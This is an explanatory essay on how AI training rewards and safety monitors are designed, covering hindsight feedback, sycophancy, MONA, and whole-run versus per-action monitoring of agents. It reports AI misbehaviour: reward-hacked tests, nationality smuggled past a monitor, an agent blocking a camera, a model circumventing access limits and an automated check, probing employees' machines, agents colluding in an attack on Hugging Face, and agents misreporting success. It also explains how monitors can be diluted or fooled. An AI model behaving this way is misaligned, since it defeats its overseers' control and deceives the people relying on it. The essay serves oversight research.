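|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by immediate ratings would find them almost equal and slightly prefer the worse one. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the other. As with mean speed in the traffic task, a correlation found before training may not hold after training.

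These results come from an easy case for hindsight. The requirement was fixed, the crucial fact was checkable, and buyers learned it within minutes. Liang and colleagues also offer a more general argument that longer hindsight is better. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, then stopping $N$ steps after the conversation distorts the comparison between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

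With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, this limit is 9 when $N = 0$, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. But the proof treats the user's preferences as fixed, and a chatbot that people consult for months may change what they want.

### Following users for days and weeks

Training on whole conversations somewhat extends the period over which replies are judged. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such training generally looks ahead across the turns of a conversation, while the paper focuses on what happens after the user leaves it. Its browser extension asks people to rate a chatbot conversation, then asks again when a related email suggests that they may have acted on it.

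In a two-week study, eight people rated 71 ChatGPT conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's answer when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. The result is only suggestive, because there were eight participants and trust was the only one of five rated qualities with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045).

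In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. After each session, users of the sycophantic chatbot reported feeling more understood and finding the conversation more helpful than users of the neutral one did. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70.

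The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. They found no significant change in how much time people spent with others. Users of the neutral version felt more understood by people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic version. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The sycophantic version would therefore have come out ahead in both single-session ratings and a one-off choice, even though it left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

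People may rate bad advice highly even after they have had time to discover that it was bad. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined over 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that might distort users' beliefs or take over their value judgements and personal decisions got more approval than average. Approval was well below average when users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But it was above average when they had come to believe something false.

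The study is observational, and the ratings are low partly because the researchers often used regret as one of the signs for identifying these cases. Still, it suggests that hindsight corrects a rating only if the user discovers the mistake. For example, a shopper finds out that a television isn't 8K, but someone whose chatbot has confirmed a conspiracy theory may remain grateful for the reply.

### Rewarding later behaviour

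A developer could instead reward a chatbot for what users do over the following month, such as how they rate later replies or how often they return. The chatbot can then earn more reward by changing the user. Suppose a reply lowers today's rating by 1 point but raises each of the user's next 30 ratings by 0.1. The reply loses 1 point if only today's rating counts, but gains 2 if all 31 ratings do. It might be an unwelcome truth that spares the user a lot of trouble, or it might persuade the user that friends are unreliable and only the chatbot understands. Both kinds of reply earn the same reward, so training encourages whichever is easier to learn.

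Experiments suggest that return visits are a poor guide to benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes trials with 3,534 people, some of whom used chatbots adjusted to seek a relationship with them. Over four weeks, these chatbots became less enjoyable, but signs of attachment grew and people became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Rewarding return visits would also reward that attachment, even though the researchers found no discernible benefit to mental or social health.

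*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) measured well-being directly, in an experiment that had regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants. Loneliness is closer to the target than return visits are, but it describes a person over weeks, so it can show that a product does harm but not which of hundreds of replies to change.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said the company tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Bing used sessions per user in much the same way. But people may return to a chatbot because it solved their problem or because they have become dependent on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 an internal OpenAI memo set a goal of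 increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the reward window short and getting foresight from somewhere else. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step $t$, MONA leaves the later rewards out of the return and maximises only

$$r_t + A_t$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $A_t$ is an overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. Approval resembles a shaping bonus, but it replaces the later rewards instead of being added to them.

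An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans if the overseer approves of each step. It has no incentive to set up a later reward, because that reward doesn't count towards the current action. Farquhar and colleagues prove this in a formal model of the agent's incentives. The agent still has an incentive to win approval for the current step, including by misleading the overseer.

Researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning reward for valid, correct tests and for code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same correct output, and then code that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld. Training with MONA produced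 better programs, although the measured reward was lower.

In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, knowing the nationality helped the model score well. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, led the model to pass on the nationality in a disguised form that a monitor didn't catch.

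The last was a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects this. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in, for twice the reward. An agent trained with MONA and accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to finish the task. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for finishing the task but too short for blocking the camera.

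MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later judged it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to get less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and they don't recommend it for current systems, whose failures people can usually still detect and correct.

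### Hindsight or foresight

Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and argue that hindsight is the riskier approach for future systems that surpass people. When they replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan task with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the cheating returned, because the model learned to write summaries that swayed the copy's decision. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) takes up the open problem of how far approval can depend on outcomes before the protection fails.

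The two sets of experiments are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because only the loan task used a faulty score. In the shop, the outcome was a fact about a television that the chatbot couldn't change, and a higher score meant a happier customer. In the loan task, the score was highest for decisions based on nationality. Hindsight removes errors in the evaluator's forecast but not faults in how the outcome is measured.

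MONA would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't cure sycophancy within a single reply. According to OpenAI's description, the training already rewarded each response separately, so the optimization window was short enough. But the thumbs ratings did not come from an evaluator who could predict how a reply would affect the user.

Each window has its own weakness:

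| Source of the reward | Errors it avoids | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|
| User's immediate rating | Sacrificing today's rating to influence later ones | Flattery, false confidence and advice with delayed costs |
| Rating after a known outcome | Promises that the outcome disproves | Harm that the user never notices, and exploiting a faulty measure of the outcome |
| User's ratings or visits over weeks | Bad service that drives people away | Dependence, changed preferences and uncertainty about which reply mattered |
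| Overseer's forecast for each reply | Plans that work only through later rewards | Misleading the overseer, and losing good plans that the overseer can't foresee |

The evidence for hindsight is strongest for purchases, code and other tasks with a checkable result. For personal advice, it seems safer to rate replies by the overseer's forecast than by the user's later behaviour, provided the overseer knows what effects to look for. The overseer may also need to read the whole conversation, since some dangers don't show in a single reply. Studies such as the one by Ibrahim and colleagues can supply knowledge of those effects without being used as a reward.

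A developer could also run a trial of several weeks before each release and keep its results out of training. This weakens the incentive to influence users but doesn't remove it, because choosing which version to release also optimises for the trial's results. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update, tried a handful on users and released the one that stood out. Choosing from a handful of versions is a much weaker form of optimisation than training, but if the criterion is how often people come back, it still favours versions that influence them to do so.

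## Approving the single actions of a long-running agent

An AI agent that works on a task for hours may take thousands of actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Many safety systems check each action separately, blocking forbidden ones, asking the user about sensitive ones and allowing the rest. The proxy's unit is a single action, while the target's unit is the whole run. The aggregation rule counts a run as acceptable if every action in it passes.

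OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how this rule failed. The company had built a model to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for another way. In one run, it was told to post its results only on the company's chat service. It spent about an hour getting around the limits on its access, then published the results on a public website.

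In another run, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. An automated check blocked the first attempt, but the model found a way past the check. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

In the second example, the model stated in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was trying to get around the check. A reviewer who read the reasoning behind that one step could have objected without seeing the rest of the run. So the check failed partly because it covered too little of each action, not only because it covered one action at a time.

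OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

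To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but gives no rates. A rerun doesn't always repeat the original misbehaviour, and because the tasks came from known incidents, the test is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI judged all the actions the safeguards missed to be of low severity. In one case it judged this way, the model explored other machines on the network without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees.

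OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the general approach, arguing that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb".

### Weak evidence adds up

A reviewer of whole runs can use evidence that is too weak to justify stopping any single action. The usual measure of such evidence is the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an action is in a harmful run and in an innocent one. Over $n$ actions, the total is

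$$L_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(\text{action } i \mid \text{harmful run})}{P(\text{action } i \mid \text{innocent run})}$$

Suppose each action is about 5 percent more likely in a harmful run than in an innocent one, which adds about 0.05 to the total log-likelihood ratio. One such action is too little evidence to stop an agent. But after about 92 actions the total is 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. If harmful and innocent runs are equally common, the odds are then 100 to 1 that this run is harmful. If only one run in 1,000 is harmful, the odds after 92 actions are about 1 to 10, and it takes about 230 actions to reach 100 to 1.

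Some actions in a harmful run will look innocent. If the scores follow a bell curve and average 0.05 in harmful runs, they must average −0.05 in innocent runs, with a standard deviation of 0.32 in both. A reviewer who compares one action from each kind of run, and guesses that the higher-scoring action came from the harmful run, will be right 59 percent of the time. Comparing total scores for 92 actions from each run, the reviewer will be right 98 percent of the time.

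In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald turned this idea into a procedure for industrial inspection, the sequential probability ratio test. The inspector keeps a running total, rejects the batch if the total rises above an upper limit, accepts it if the total falls below a lower limit, and otherwise examines another item. The upper limit bounds the chance of a false alarm, however long the run lasts. In an innocent run, the likelihood ratio has an expected value of 1 at every step, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent.

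This guarantee holds only if each term takes account of the actions before it. Suppose a user asks an agent to test the security of the user's own website. Nearly everything the agent does will look slightly suspicious for the same reason, and a monitor that adds 0.05 each time will count one fact 92 times. A real monitor also has to estimate these probabilities, usually with a language model, because nobody knows exactly how harmful runs differ from innocent ones.

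### False alarms add up too

Checks on single actions have no such protection. If a check wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent actions, and its mistakes are independent, the share of innocent runs with at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.999^n$:

| Actions in the run | Innocent runs flagged at 0.1% per action | At 0.001% per action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
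| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |

A stricter cut-off brings the false alarms down but misses more of the real dangers. If innocent actions follow a bell curve and grave ones average 4 standard deviations higher, a cut-off that flags 0.1 percent of innocent actions catches 82 percent of the grave ones. A cut-off that flags 0.001 percent catches only 40 percent. A developer who lengthens an agent's runs therefore has to set the cut-off again, as with a toxicity filter moved from replies to conversations. (If false alarms cluster in a few unusual tasks, they affect fewer runs, but the reviewers still get the same number of alarms.)

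Reading whole runs also produces false alarms, mainly because most runs are innocent. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), language models read agent logs that the evaluation organisation METR had labelled by hand. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent logs, the best models caught nearly all the cases of reward hacking and about 80 percent of those in which an agent hid its abilities. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of them and made severe attempts to evade monitoring in around 2 percent.

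These figures describe different behaviours, but together they give a rough idea of the workload. If 200 of 10,000 sessions are bad, an auditor that catches 80 percent of them finds 160. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 innocent sessions, so about three quarters of its alarms are false.

The same auditor can still measure how common the problem is. It flags 6.5 percent of all sessions, and a developer who knows both of its error rates can work backwards:

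$$\frac{6.5 - 5}{80 - 5} = 2\%$$

An auditor can thus be accurate about a population even when most of its verdicts on individual sessions are wrong. Hall and Thompson similarly conclude from their tests that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how often agents misbehave, but not good enough where it is essential to catch nearly every case.

Reviewing in stages can reduce the workload. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence of four stages: probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigating agent, and people. In the example, suppose a second reviewer examines the 650 flagged sessions, confirms 90 percent of the bad ones and clears 90 percent of the others. That leaves 144 true alarms and 49 false ones. The gain would be smaller if the second reviewer tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

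### Conversations and the people who have them

Chatbots have a similar problem when they judge messages one at a time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, give the example of a teenager who wants to send more gifts to a livestreamer that evening. The message seems harmless, but in the previous one the teenager admitted to borrowing from a classmate and secretly spending the family's money on gifts.

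In May 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to make better use of such context when a user might be at risk of suicide, self-harm or harming others. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports how much more often the chatbot gave the intended safe response in difficult test cases:

| Where the warning signs were | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
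| Earlier in a long conversation | +50% | +16% |
| In separate conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | +39% | +52% |

OpenAI gives no starting rates and doesn't say whether the improvements are percentages or percentage points. But a rate can't exceed 100 percent, so an improvement of 52 percent means the earlier rate was at most 66 percent. The tests were deliberately hard, so they don't show how often ChatGPT failed real users.

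A model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, to carry context from one conversation to another. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake can affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

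### What one agent's record leaves out

Reading every transcript in full may still not be enough when agents work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July on agents it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

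The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each covering a single agent's run. They relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them to work out what had happened. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, 9 were from agents that got their assignments from one coordinating agent, either directly or through other agents. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of succeeding at their task but gave the other agents useful information. In a single transcript, such an experiment could look like an ordinary failure.

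Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so a reviewer reading single transcripts could have stopped these agents one by one. But the reviewer would probably have missed the scale of the cooperation and who was directing it. METR did not test this, because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the scope of its investigation.

Counting how often an action occurs across runs can reveal a common cause that no single run would. Suppose one innocent run in 100 uses some shared service in an odd way. In a batch of 1,000 runs, about ten should do so. If 60 do, they almost certainly have something in common, even though each looks like an ordinary oddity on its own.

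Someone still has to recognise what the pattern means. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that a security alert on 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack, led its staff to agents communicating through a shared service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the communication at the time.

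### Evidence for the smaller unit

Reviewing single actions might have worked well in this case. The test ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, including a second model that checks sensitive actions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tried. An attack on another company includes steps that are plainly dangerous by themselves, and a reviewer can recognize those without seeing the whole trajectory.

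For chatbots, scores for single turns can correlate strongly with scores for whole conversations. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with psychiatric vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Automated judges rated the risk of the chatbots' behaviour in each turn and over the whole conversation. The average turn score correlated at 0.87 with the conversation score.

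The study's design made this agreement likely. Each conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, so a serious failure was rarely followed by many harmless turns that would lower the average. The nine chatbots also differed widely in overall risk, and pooling them raises the correlation, as two very bad systems did for translation metrics. Even with a correlation of 0.87, the turn average leaves about a quarter of the variance in conversation scores unexplained.

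Weilnhammer and colleagues argue for judging whole conversations, because risk generally rose as the conversations went on. But one of their experiments shows the value of acting on a single turn. They took the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower than in a matched conversation that kept the original reply.

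Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 13 models on 715 single messages and 100 four-turn conversations. The models' average scores on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.73, so single-turn tests are a reasonable first guide to which models are safer. InternLM2.5-20B came first on single messages and third on conversations, while GLM-4-32B came sixth on single messages and first on conversations. The correlation is between model averages, like Robinson's between states, so it doesn't show that a monitor can judge a particular conversation from one message. Even GLM-4-32B, the best model on conversations, gave responses that made a risk worse in six of the ten conversations where the user first built up a relationship and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy.

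### Delay, dilution and privacy

Judging a run after it has finished is too late to prevent any harm. *PASTABench* (2026) criticizes existing tests of whole trajectories for this reason, and tests of single steps for missing risks that accumulate. A running total can catch those risks during the run, but it takes time to build up. If an agent acts every ten seconds, 92 actions take about 15 minutes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, which would give the same agent time for another 180 actions. That may be soon enough to stop an attack that develops over days, but not if the next action deletes a database.

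*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) proposes considering the whole trajectory before every action. Over a run of 1,000 actions, a monitor that rereads everything each time has to process 500,500 action records, compared with 1,000 if it reads each action once. To reduce this processing, the method condenses the evidence into a compact representation, which, like ChatGPT's safety summaries, can leave out a detail that later matters.

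Larger units can also hide a single grave act. In the earlier example, suppose one action adds 5 to the running total, enough to pass the limit of 4.6 by itself. If 999 innocent actions averaging −0.05 came first, the total is already about −50, and adding 5 doesn't set off the alarm. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, which prevents an agent from building up credit by behaving well. With this reset, Wald's guarantee no longer holds, and any innocent run will set off a false alarm if it lasts long enough.

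Language models that read long records can miss or understate serious misconduct. METR used AI agents to analyse the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. One of the agents under investigation had used stolen credentials and disguised what it was doing, but the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that two of seven monitors did almost perfectly on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones.

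Checking across conversations raises a larger privacy concern than checking one message, because the system has to keep information about the user instead of discarding the message afterwards. OpenAI says that it limits safety summaries to serious risks and keeps them only for a limited time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that trained staff who assess a flagged account also look at patterns of behaviour over time, with restricted access to user information. OpenAI doesn't say in either description how many users have such a summary or how often staff read their conversations, so outsiders can't weigh the loss of privacy against the harm prevented.

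Developers have reason to keep checking single actions after adding a monitor for whole runs, because that monitor can respond too late or let many harmless actions mask a harmful one. An irreversible action needs approval before the agent takes it, however harmless the run has been so far. The whole-run monitor's running total can catch a harmful plan even when each step passes its own check. The two checks need a shared limit on false alarms. If a developer sets each one to interrupt at most 0.5 percent of innocent runs of the expected length, the two together will interrupt at most 1 percent.
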